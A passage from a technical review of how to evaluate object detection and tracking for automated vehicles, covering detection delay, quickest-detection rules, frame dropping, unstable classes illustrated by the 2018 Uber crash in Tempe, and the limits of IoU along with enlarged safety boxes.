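Average delay has two weaknesses as evidence that a detector meets a frame limit. First, it can hide a missed object. A detector that finds 99 objects immediately and never finds the hundredth has a clipped mean delay of only 0.3 frames. Second, the conversion to probabilities gives most weight to the settings with the shortest delays, which generally have the most false alarms. Delays of 1 frame at a loose threshold and 14 at a strict one give a combined score of 2.5. A car cannot drive with three false alarms for every real object, so its developer needs the delay at the threshold the car uses.

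### New objects in recent trackers

The detectors in that comparison are from before 2020, but newer designs can have the same difficulty with new objects. *SCATR* (Cheong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies lidar trackers in which one neural network both detects and tracks. The network carries a slot forward for each object it already follows and uses a separate set of slots to detect new ones. New objects are rare after the first frame of a training sequence, so the network mostly learns to suppress this second set.

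The baseline network's average confidence in correct detections was 0.425 for objects it was already tracking and 0.214 for new ones. The team then changed the training so that a leftover tracking slot could also be matched to a new object, and randomly withheld some slots so that the network had to find tracked objects again. Confidence rose to 0.560 for tracked objects and 0.305 for new ones. Misses on the nuScenes validation data fell by a third, from 26,490 to 17,556, and false alarms fell slightly.

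Cheong and colleagues do not report delay in frames, but applying one threshold to all objects would probably delay the detection of new ones, because their confidence must first rise to a level that tracked objects reach easily. Even after the improved training, new objects scored little more than half as high as tracked ones. A lower threshold for new objects close to the car's path might be worth the extra false alarms.

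### Scores for an object's whole appearance

nuScenes has its own measure of delay, the track initialisation duration. It is the time from the beginning of an object's annotated track until the tracker first detects the object, averaged over all objects. An object the tracker never finds counts with the full length of its annotated track. Caesar and colleagues introduced it together with a measure of the longest gap in a track, because a car can tolerate many short interruptions better than one that lasts several seconds.

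With two annotated frames a second, the measure can only distinguish delays in steps of half a second, or 7 m of travel at 50 km/h. It also gives little weight to some of the worst failures. A child who is in view for one second before a collision and is never detected adds only one second to the total, while a parked car detected after four seconds adds four seconds. Lao and Sundaramoorthi treat missed objects in the same way, so their average delays share the problem.

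The Airborne Object Tracking challenge, which Amazon's drone division ran in 2021, came closer to a pass-or-fail rule. Entrants had to find other aircraft in video from a flying camera, and each encounter was scored as a whole. A system received credit for an encounter only if it had tracked the other aircraft for a minimum time, early enough in the approach. A cap on false alarms per flight hour kept entrants from reporting everything. The equivalent for a car would be the share of new objects that it detects within each object's own frame limit. Under that score, the child would count as one failure however briefly she was in view.

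### Quickest detection

The three-in-a-row rule discards all its evidence after a single miss. Quickest detection, a branch of statistics, offers a better way to add up evidence. It is used to find the rule that soonest detects a change in a signal's probability distribution, at an unknown moment, for a given rate of false alarms. Lao and Sundaramoorthi apply it to objects coming into view.

The standard method is the cumulative-sum rule. For each frame, it computes how much more likely the detector's output is with an object present than without one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score. If the score falls below zero, the rule resets it to zero. Without the reset, a long stretch of empty road would lower the score so far that the rule would need many more frames to detect a new object. The rule declares an object when the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means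 fewer false alarms but longer delays.

A weak detector might report a pedestrian in 8 of 15 frames when she is present, and raise a false alarm at the same spot in 1 of 15 frames when she is absent. A report is then 8 times as likely when she is present, and a frame without a report is half as likely (7/15 against 14/15). If each frame's score is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, a report adds 3 points and a frame without one subtracts 1. The threshold in this example is 10 points.

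| Frame | Pedestrian in view | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes (false alarm) | 3 |
| 2 | no | no | 2 |
| 3 | no | no | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 |
| 5 | yes (birth) | yes | 3 |
| 6 | yes | yes | 6 |
| 7 | yes | no | 5 |
| 8 | yes | yes | 8 |
| 9 | yes | yes | 11, object declared |

The effect of the false alarm in frame 1 fades, and the miss in frame 7 lowers the sum by only one point. The three-in-a-row rule would have started again after frame 7 and could not have confirmed the pedestrian before frame 10. Counting the birth frame, the cumulative sum takes 8.8 frames on average to declare her, while the three-in-a-row rule takes 12.0. The cumulative sum also raises fewer false alarms at an empty spot, one in about 4,700 frames compared with one in 3,600.

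The rule is provably optimal in that no other rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter average delay when the object appears at the least favourable moment. The proof assumes that the frames are independent and that both distributions are known. Because the result concerns an average, it sets no upper bound on the delay for any one object. Lao and Sundaramoorthi's phrase "guaranteed minimum delay" therefore does not mean that detection is guaranteed within the frame limit.

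In a real video, the object also moves, so the rule must match boxes across successive frames. Lao and Sundaramoorthi estimate a path for each candidate, assuming nearly constant velocity, and add up the evidence from boxes close to that path. Their full algorithm re-estimates the whole path in every frame, so its computation grows with the square of the number of frames. A faster version updates only the newest position. It loses the optimality guarantee but performed about as well in their tests, and typically ran at 40 to 100 frames a second, excluding the detector's computing time.

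On KITTI's 917 annotated objects, the method had a lower average delay than each of the detectors it was built on, at every false-alarm rate tested. A per-frame score can fail to show how much a detector will gain from the cumulative sum. Two versions of a detector called SSD performed almost identically on their own, but the version with larger input images gained more. The researchers infer that this version's results were more consistent from frame to frame, so evidence built up faster.

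The independence assumption matters most for hard objects. Suppose the detector in the example reports one pedestrian in a dark coat in only one frame out of ten. Her score then falls by 0.6 points a frame on average, and reaches 10 only through a lucky run of reports. Reaching 10 takes about 950 frames on average, or a minute and a half at ten frames a second. A rule that requires three reports in a row would take 1,110 frames on average. No rule for combining frames can help much if the frames contain little evidence, so hard objects need a better detector, another sensor or a slower car.

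Researchers have since used related methods to detect when a tracker has lost its object. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also reports an average detection delay, measured from the moment tracking fails. Its alarms can come later for slow-moving objects, because the track drifts away from them gradually and the evidence accumulates slowly.

### Expecting objects where they tend to appear

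A tracker can also confirm a new object sooner if it uses information about where new objects are likely to appear. *A Semantic and Occlusion-Aware GM-PHD Filter* (Menezes and Campbell, 2026) distinguishes between when an object enters the scene, when the detector first reports it, and when the tracker starts a track, and tries to shorten the delay between the last two. Its tracker maintains a map of the expected number of objects in each area, and a detection starts a track more readily where the map already allows for new arrivals. These areas are along the edges of regions hidden behind obstacles, on pavements, and at the limits of the sensor's view.

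The proposed tracker was tested on a simulated junction with six pedestrians, who often disappeared behind cars and buildings. In the basic version of the test, it had a shorter average delay in all 100 runs than a tracker that treats new objects as equally likely to appear anywhere. It was also faster in 72 runs than a stronger alternative, which spreads only part of that probability evenly. The advantage was smaller on KITTI, where the proposed tracker matched or beat the two alternatives for 72% and 70% of objects, respectively.

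A competing tracker expects a new object wherever the detector has just reported something. It confirmed new objects at least as quickly as Menezes and Campbell's tracker in 95 of the 100 runs. But as the simulation added more false detections, a growing share of the competitor's tracks were false, while the precision of Menezes and Campbell's tracker stayed high. A confirmation delay is therefore of little use for comparing trackers unless the number of false tracks is also reported.

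Menezes and Campbell measure delay from the first detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian for three seconds and the tracker then starts a track at once, the measured delay is zero. The frame limit has to cover both detection and starting the track, so a developer also needs the time from birth to first detection and has to add the two delays for each object. Adding the averages would hide cases in which an object that was hard to detect is also hard to confirm.

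### Delay from skipped frames

Some systems skip frames to save energy. *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking* (Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer, 2023) tested four lidar detectors on KITTI while skipping zero to nine of every ten frames. The tracker filled the gaps by predicting where known objects had moved. With one of the detectors, skipping every second frame reduced the computer's power draw from 270 to 194 W, while HOTA, a common overall tracking score, fell only from 77.1 to 72.0.

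Prediction can't help with an object that has no track yet. If the detector processes one frame in ten, a new object waits up to nine frames before the detector can find it. In four cases out of ten, this wait alone exceeds the child's limit of five frames. Henning and colleagues show a car that comes out from behind a building and goes undetected for too long. They point out that averaged scores like HOTA do not directly represent this risk, and they suggest a minimum share of frames that the system must always process.

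The frame limit determines what share of frames the system must process. If the system processes one frame in every n and needs two consecutive processed frames to confirm an object, the worst-case delay is 2n − 1 frames with a detector that never misses. To meet the child's limit of five frames, the system must therefore process at least one frame in three. A system may also skip frames because it is too slow to process them all. Cheong and colleagues report that their tracker runs at 2.9 frames a second on one data-centre graphics card, so with a sensor that delivers ten frames a second, it would process fewer than one in three.

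*Advancing Frame-Dropping in Multi-Object Tracking-by-Detection Systems* (Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, presents a method meant to reduce the delay while keeping the energy savings. A fast camera detector looks at every frame. If it finds an object within about 25 m that matches no predicted track, the system processes the lidar frame it would otherwise have skipped. With one detector scheduled to process one frame in ten, these extra checks raised the share of processed frames to 23%, HOTA from 46.0 to 54.5, and power from 256 to 270 W.

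The method estimates distance from the height of an object's bounding box in the camera image, assuming that the object is 1.5 m tall. A child who is 1.1 m tall and 25 m away would appear to be 34 m away, so she would not trigger the lidar until she was about 18 m from the car, which is the distance the car in the running example needs to stop from 50 km/h. If the camera detector misses her, the lidar cannot detect her until its next scheduled frame, which is why Henning and colleagues keep the fixed schedule as a fallback.

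## Giving a new object the right class

Detecting an object within the frame limit lets the planner react to it, but the object's class largely determines the reaction. A wrong class therefore does the most harm when the planner treats it very differently from the correct one.

### What the planner does with the class

The software usually uses an object's class to choose a motion model, the set of assumptions from which it predicts the object's path. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) based the model in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* on Trajectron++, a forecasting program in which vehicles cannot slide sideways but pedestrians can move in any direction. In one demonstration, they set every road user's class to "pedestrian" with complete certainty, and their model predicted that all of them, including the cars, would move ahead at walking speed.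 A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in three seconds and a walker about 4 m, so a vehicle relying on that forecast might pull out in front of the car.

Software can also use an object's class to predict its goal. For example, it will generally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. The planner may set its safety margin by class, passing a traffic cone at half a metre, for instance, but a person at a metre and a half. In some systems, the class determines whether an object counts as an obstacle. All of these uses of the class except setting the safety margin played a part in the first death of a pedestrian hit by an automated test car.

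### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

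| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle (radar) | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | vehicle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
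| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | bicycle | still in the car's path; suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
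| 0.02 | 39 | | the operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | the operator brakes |

The radar first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 m away, which was early enough for the car to stop. Although the software limited its own braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, it could still have stopped the car in about 41 m. It therefore had more than three seconds to recognise the danger, but did so only when the car was 22 m away.

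The software lost that time because it kept changing the woman's class. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object several times. When she kept a class long enough to build up some history, the software used the wrong goal for her. The goal for vehicles and bicycles was to follow their lane, so the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, not across it. Objects classed as "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

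Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either. The software did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from observed velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to intervene but received no alert. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, so it braked least in the most serious emergencies. The car had slowed from 45 to 39 mph only because it was about to turn right. Full braking at 7 m/s², starting 0.3 s after the software recognised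 the emergency, would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, not the perception software. It attributed this failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a video, and she looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. They also included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

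The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage software limitations that it should have expected. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system braked 1.4 s before the original time of impact and avoided her in 17 of the variations, mostly by giving her time to walk clear.

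After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 s before impact and began braking more than 4 s before impact. The simulation included other updates, so it does not show how much each change contributed.

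### Classes that change from frame to frame

The earlier definition of correct classification requires only that the first report of an object have the right class. The Tempe crash suggests that the class should also stay right for as long as the object matters. A test could check this with a formal rule, such as the one in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) that if a pedestrian is detected with a probability above 0.8, that probability must not fall below 0.7 during the next second.

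Common scores barely reflect changes in an object's predicted class over time. Detection scores such as AP don't account for time, and *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) points out that tracking scores mainly measure whether the tracker links the right detections. A tracker that kept one unbroken track on a pedestrian could score almost as well even if her predicted class changed every half second.

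Ivanovic and colleagues looked for class changes in the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which contains 1,118 hours of recorded driving and the software's class probabilities for each road user. The most probable class changed at least once for 2.1% of road users. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown", but about 14,500 road users switched between two known classes. In one case, the software classified a pedestrian as a car even though the pedestrian was right beside the recording vehicle, waiting to cross, so distance alone does not explain the errors.

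Ivanovic and colleagues tried taking a majority vote over the last five frames, or half a second, but it corrected only 1 to 3% of the class switches. A five-frame vote can only remove a wrong class that lasts one or two frames, so most of the switches evidently lasted longer. Once a wrong class has lasted three frames, it wins the vote, and the vote then delays the return to the correct class by two frames.

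The traffic-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), built for small in-car computers, goes further and locks the class. It weights each frame's vote by confidence, and once a known class has enough support, it keeps reporting that class whatever the classifier returns later, including "unknown". A lock on "unknown", however, is easily replaced by a known class. Locking is sensible for signs, because they don't change and the car soon passes them. It would be risky for people, because a worker locked in as a traffic cone would keep that class even after he started to walk.

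The software can also pass its uncertainty on to the planner, either as a set of possible classes or as a probability for each. Ivanovic and colleagues trained their forecasting model on class probabilities and tested it on recordings from Tokyo, in which the software was often unsure. The positions it predicted three seconds ahead were off by 1.35 m on average, compared with 1.41 m when the same model received only the most probable class and 1.52 m for Trajectron++. The average gain is modest, but in one example with a vehicle whose class was very uncertain, using the full probabilities reduced the final error by 3.9 m. The method depends on well-calibrated probabilities. In the Lyft data, the most probable class had a probability above 90% on average, even though some of those classes were wrong.

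Newer models that accept free-text class names have the same instability. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) compared three methods that assign a class to every pixel of a drone's video. Between consecutive sampled frames, 16 to 29% of pixels changed class. Camera motion caused some of these changes, but correcting for it in a separate comparison of one method reduced the share only from 30 to 26%. Pixels at the edges of objects may change class without changing the class of any object, so these figures are not directly comparable with Lyft's 2.1%.

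### Equal error rates with unequal consequences

A confusion matrix shows how often a detector gives each true class each possible label. Take an invented test with 1,000 objects of each of three classes, standing at the edge of the lane:

| Reported class | True pedestrian | True cyclist | True cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 940 | 20 | 30 |
| Cyclist | 30 | 970 | 0 |
| Cone | 30 | 10 | 970 |

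The detector labels 3% of pedestrians as cones and 3% of cones as pedestrians. Its accuracy is 96.0%, and both errors lower it by the same amount.

Suppose the planner slows to 30 km/h for a pedestrian or cyclist but passes cones at 50 km/h, and one pedestrian in 1,000 steps into the lane when the car is 15 m away. If the car reacts at once and has the brakes of the running example, it stops with 7.5 m to spare from 30 km/h but hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h from 50 km/h. Mistaking pedestrians for cones therefore causes 30 collisions for every million pedestrians passed. In the opposite error, the car slows for a cone and loses 2.4 s over 50 m, which adds up to 20 hours of delay for every million cones.

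Developers could adjust the detector so that it reports only 15 pedestrians as cones but 60 cones as pedestrians. Accuracy would fall to 95.5%, but the number of collisions would halve.

The 30 pedestrians reported as cyclists do no harm here because the planner treats both classes alike. In Tempe, the label "bicycle" was harmful because it came with the goal of following the lane. The harm from an error therefore depends on the planner and the situation, and a fixed penalty for each pair of classes cannot measure it.

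### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

For a simple planner, the consequences can be calculated exactly. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) consider a car approaching a crosswalk where there may be a pedestrian, some other obstacle or nothing. The road is divided into cells, and the car's speed is a whole number. The car must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell. They write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

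The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each column of the confusion matrix by its total, which gives the probability of each report for each true class. Missed objects have their own row, "empty".
2. For every position and speed of the car, look up what the planner does after each possible report.
3. Add up the probabilities of all reports that lead to the same next position and speed. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state.
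4. Use a program called a probabilistic model checker to add up the probabilities of all journeys that obey the rules.

If the car moves one cell at a time, it can decide in the last cell, so its chance of stopping is roughly the probability of one correct report. At higher speeds it has to slow down over several cells. If that takes three correct reports in a row and the detector is right 63% of the time, its chance of stopping falls to 25%.

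In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) try to fix two weaknesses of the ordinary confusion matrix for this purpose. First, it mixes near and distant objects, so they compute a separate matrix for each 10 m of distance. Second, it counts every object, although detecting one person is enough for a planner to stop for a group of three. They therefore replace the classes with statements the planner uses. The true label for each frame and distance band is no object, a pedestrian, an obstacle, or both, so detecting any one of the three people gives the correct label.

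The first test ran a camera detector, an older version of YOLO trained on other images, on 85 scenes from nuScenes. The detector found only 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 m. The calculated probability that the car obeyed the rules was about 20% at the lowest speed and lower at higher speeds. Using a separate matrix for each distance doubled this probability at low speeds, because the single matrix had also applied the detector's poor long-range results to the last few metres. The new statements raised the probability further.

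Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* repeats the analysis with PointPillars, a lidar detector, on the full nuScenes validation data. The counts in it show what happened to pedestrians at each distance:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as another obstacle | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 2,907 | 64% | 1.9% | 34% |
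| 11–20 m | 8,222 | 66% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 21–30 m | 6,887 | 62% | 2.8% | 35% |
| 31–40 m | 5,484 | 60% | 6.5% | 33% |

Misses are far more common than wrong classes. Many misses probably involve people who are mostly hidden, because nuScenes annotates them too. But the share of misses hardly changes with distance, while wrong classes are more than ten times as common at 31–40 m as at 11–20 m.

That matters because a planner often needs the class early. In the example with the cones, the car should have slowed to 30 km/h by the time it is 15 m from the pedestrian. Slowing gently, at 2 m/s², takes 31 m, and the car travels another 4 m during the 0.3 s response. The planner therefore needs the class at about 50 m, but the table has no pedestrians beyond 40 m. A safer planner would slow for anything the size of a person until the detector had ruled a person out.

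Badithela also found a flaw in the four statements. A lidar covers all directions, so a pedestrian detected behind the car could make up for one missed in front of it. Badithela therefore divided each distance band into segments about as wide as a car and required the right label in each segment. Within 10 m, the share of correct labels where only pedestrians were present fell from 72% to 65%. The calculated chance of stopping for a pedestrian also fell, to a value between those of the two earlier methods.

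The detector with the highest pedestrian recall is not always the best. A developer can raise recall by accepting weaker evidence for pedestrians, but the car then stops more often when there are none. In the chapter's model, a detector with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.8 reports a pedestrian in 12% of frames when the crosswalk contains only another kind of obstacle. The rules treat both a needless stop and driving on towards a pedestrian as violations. A developer who considers driving on far worse would have to weight the probabilities of the two violations before comparing detectors.

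The calculation can also run backwards, from a required level of safety to a required detection rate. In one example, the pedestrian is d cells away, and the car must obey the rules with a probability of at least 0.99·(1 − 0.1d). For this planner, that probability is at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians the detector reports correctly. It is therefore enough if

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063·d

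At one cell, this means 96% of pedestrians. For other obstacles, 30% is enough, because the planner does not have to do anything special for them. These numbers only illustrate the method, since they rest on an assumed safety requirement of 89% at one cell, dropping to zero at ten.

These probabilities also assume that nothing at the crosswalk moves, that the detector places every object correctly and that errors in successive frames are independent. They don't include a tracker, which could keep track of a pedestrian through a missed frame, and this makes the results pessimistic. Assuming independence can make them too optimistic, because wrong classes, like misses, can persist from one frame to the next.

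### Objects outside the trained classes

A confusion matrix covers only the classes that someone put into it. A detector trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians may report a loose horse as one of the three or not report it at all.

Some researchers train detectors to find such objects without naming them. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) estimates how likely it is that a region contains any object, known or unknown, rather than background. To test this, the researchers had to add annotations by hand to an existing image collection, because otherwise a correctly detected unknown object would count as a false alarm. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) presents OP3Det, a similar detector for three-dimensional data that learns what objects look like from models trained on ordinary images.

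Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever a user describes in words. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, apply this idea to driving without training a new model. Adding "horse" to the list of objects to find is easy, but someone still has to anticipate that horses might appear. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* also argues that long lists of hand-written names contain overlapping meanings and work poorly for discovering new objects.

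*Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) drops the usual classes and labels each object as harmful or harmless, depending on whether it endangers the automated vehicle. For debris, this is closer to the information a planner needs. Taken literally, though, the criterion fails in the most important case, where the vehicle endangers a person. It would label a child harmless because a child poses little danger to the vehicle.

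Detecting an unknown object is only useful if the planner makes safe assumptions about it. Uber's software had a class for unknown objects and repeatedly classified the woman in Tempe as unknown. The harm came from the rule that such objects do not move. A safer rule would keep the object's measured velocity and allow for any movement plausible for an object of its size.

### Braking for any obstacle

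If class is so unreliable, a car could brake for any obstacle and classify it later. The argument is strong for an obstacle already in the car's path, since the car must not hit it whether it is a person, a horse or a fallen tree. In Tempe, the software detected 1.5 s before impact that something was partly in the car's lane. Full braking at that point would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 19 mph, and the woman might have walked clear before the car arrived, as she did in most of Volvo's simulations.

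But until then she was outside the lane, so the rule would not have applied. Stopping in time required predicting that she would enter it, and her velocity would have been enough for that without a class. The road worker standing next to the lane is a harder case, because he is not moving yet and only his class distinguishes him from a cone. A rule about obstacles in the car's path can therefore serve as a minimum, but the car still needs tracking and classification.

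The main drawback is false braking. If a detector wrongly reports an obstacle in the car's path in one frame out of 100,000, a car that processes ten frames a second brakes for nothing about every three hours. Suppose another car is following 10 m behind, both are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes a second to react. If both cars brake at 7 m/s², the second hits the first while going 25 km/h faster. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's automated cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not link these collisions to false braking, but they show that people in following vehicles would bear much of the risk.

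A planner can shorten the stopping distance by braking gently while it waits for more evidence. If a car travelling at 50 km/h slows at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes fully, it stops in 4.7 m less than if it had held its speed for that second. This offsets about three frames of detection delay. If the alarm proves false after that second, the following car is only 1 m closer.

Output can also be unstable when a system does not assign classes. Occupancy networks divide the space around a car into small cells and estimate which are filled, so they can represent any kind of obstacle. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, report that the output of camera-based versions often flickers from frame to frame and that this impairs driving decisions. They developed an add-on that uses earlier frames to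 suppress the flicker. A planner that brakes for every filled cell would need such a filter or a confirmation rule, so it would again have to wait for more evidence before braking.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This is mildly encouraging, but the company was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where braking takes less than a third of the distance it takes at 45 mph. Far fewer situations call for emergency braking at that speed, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same software would brake unnecessarily on a faster road.

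## Placing the object accurately: what intersection over union does and does not guarantee

A planner also needs data on which part of the road a detected object occupies. Most tests score the position of a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A box 10 pixels wide that is shifted sideways by 2 pixels also scores 0.67 (8/12). In general, a sideways shift by a fraction s of the width gives an IoU of (1 − s)/(1 + s), whatever the size of the box.

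### What the score leaves out

Because IoU measures errors relative to the size of the object, the predicted box for a large object can be several metres out of place and still count as correct. The usual minimum of 0.5 permits a shift of up to a third of the object's length. Seen from above, that is 0.2 m for a pedestrian measuring 0.6 m from front to back, but 4 m for a 12 m lorry. If the lorry is standing 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, allowing for a 4 m error reduces the frame limit in the running example from five to two.

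The direction of the error doesn't affect the score either. Suppose the 100-pixel box surrounds the rear of a 2 m wide car parked to the right of the lane, so that a 20-pixel shift equals 0.4 m. The IoU is 0.67 whether the predicted box is too far left or too far right. A shift to the left marks 0.4 m of free road as occupied, while a shift to the right leaves 0.4 m of the car uncovered on the side where traffic passes.

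A box in a camera image also doesn't determine how far away the object is. With a typical lens, an adult 1.7 m tall at 25 m and a child 1.1 m tall at 16 m both appear 68 pixels high. Even a box with an IoU of 1 doesn't show whether the vehicle has 25 m or 16 m to stop. To get the distance, the planner needs a lidar, a second camera, or an assumption about the person's height or the slope of the road.

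### A higher score with less safety

A predicted box with a higher IoU can be more dangerous. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) compares two predicted boxes for a pedestrian. One has an IoU above 0.5 but leaves part of her body outside. The other contains her entirely but is so large that its IoU is below 0.5.

For example, a pedestrian's true box might be 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall. A predicted box that omits 15 cm of her width has an IoU of 0.70. A box that fully encloses her but is 1 m wide and 1.9 m tall has an IoU of 0.45. The usual IoU threshold accepts the first box and rejects the second. If the planner treats everything outside the box as free road, the vehicle could hit her when it relies on the first box, but not when it relies on the second.

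The example depends on a planner that keeps no distance from the box. With a 20 cm margin, the first box would be safe too, but only because of the margin, and somebody would have to show that the margin is large enough for every error the detector may make.

Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. To achieve this, they add a safety post-processor, a small program between the detector and the planner that enlarges every box by a fixed factor. They set the factor to the largest enlargement that any predicted box in the training images would have needed.

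### How much enlargement is always enough

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, derive a factor that does not depend on a sample of images. If the IoU of the predicted and true boxes is at least α, then multiplying the predicted box's width and height by

k = (2 − α)/α

while keeping its centre fixed always covers the true box. The proof concerns upright rectangles in an image. Let P be the predicted box, T the true box and I their overlap, which is also a rectangle.

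1. The union of P and T is at least as large as T. The area of I is at least α times the union, so it is also at least α times the area of T. T therefore has at most 1/α times the area of I.
2. Since I lies inside T, T is at least as wide and as tall as I. The ratio of their areas is the ratio of the widths times the ratio of the heights. Neither ratio is below 1, so neither can be above 1/α. If I has width w, T is at most w/α wide.
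3. In the worst case, I touches one side of T, and all the missing width, w/α − w, is on the other side. To reach that far, half the width of I must grow from w/2 to w/2 + w/α − w, which is (2 − α)/α times as much. The same holds for the height.
4. The post-processor enlarges P, not I. But P contains I and is at least as large, so the same factor moves each edge of P outwards at least as far as the matching edge of I. The enlarged P therefore contains the enlarged I, which contains T.

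No smaller factor is always enough. Suppose a box covers a pedestrian's full height but only the left 30 cm of her 60 cm width. The IoU is 0.5, so the factor is 3, and the enlarged box is 90 cm wide. It extends 30 cm beyond her on the left and just reaches her right edge.

Schuster and colleagues compared these factors with the enlargement that real predictions needed. They trained a small version of the YOLO detector on images from a driving simulator and measured the widths of its boxes for cars in the training images:

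| IoU at least | Worst-case factor | Largest measured factor | Average measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

On average, a box needed to grow by only a few per cent, but the largest measured factors are much closer to the worst case. At an IoU of at least 0.5, the largest factor is ten standard deviations above the average. Such a value would practically never occur if the errors followed a bell curve, so a developer should not set the factor by adding a few standard deviations to the average. The measured factors are probably also lower than they would be on new images, because detectors tend to place boxes more accurately on the images they were trained on.

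If the planner adds a buffer of its own, the post-processor can enlarge the box less. For a buffer of X on each side and an object that can appear at most W wide, the remaining factor is

k = max((2 − α)/α − 2X/W, 1)

A 50 cm buffer barely reduces the enlargement factor for cars. The largest car that German law allows is 7 m long and 2.5 m wide, so it can appear up to 7.43 m wide when it stands at an angle, and the factor for an IoU of 0.5 falls only from 3 to 2.87. For a pedestrian at most 1 m wide, the same buffer reduces the factor to 2. If the IoU is always at least 0.9, a buffer of about 0.8 m is enough for cars without any enlargement.

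The theorem assumes an IoU of at least α and gives no reason to expect a detector to achieve it. It does not help when the detector misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge. It also does not cover the rotated boxes that lidar detectors usually report for objects seen from above, because the overlap of two such boxes may not be a rectangle.

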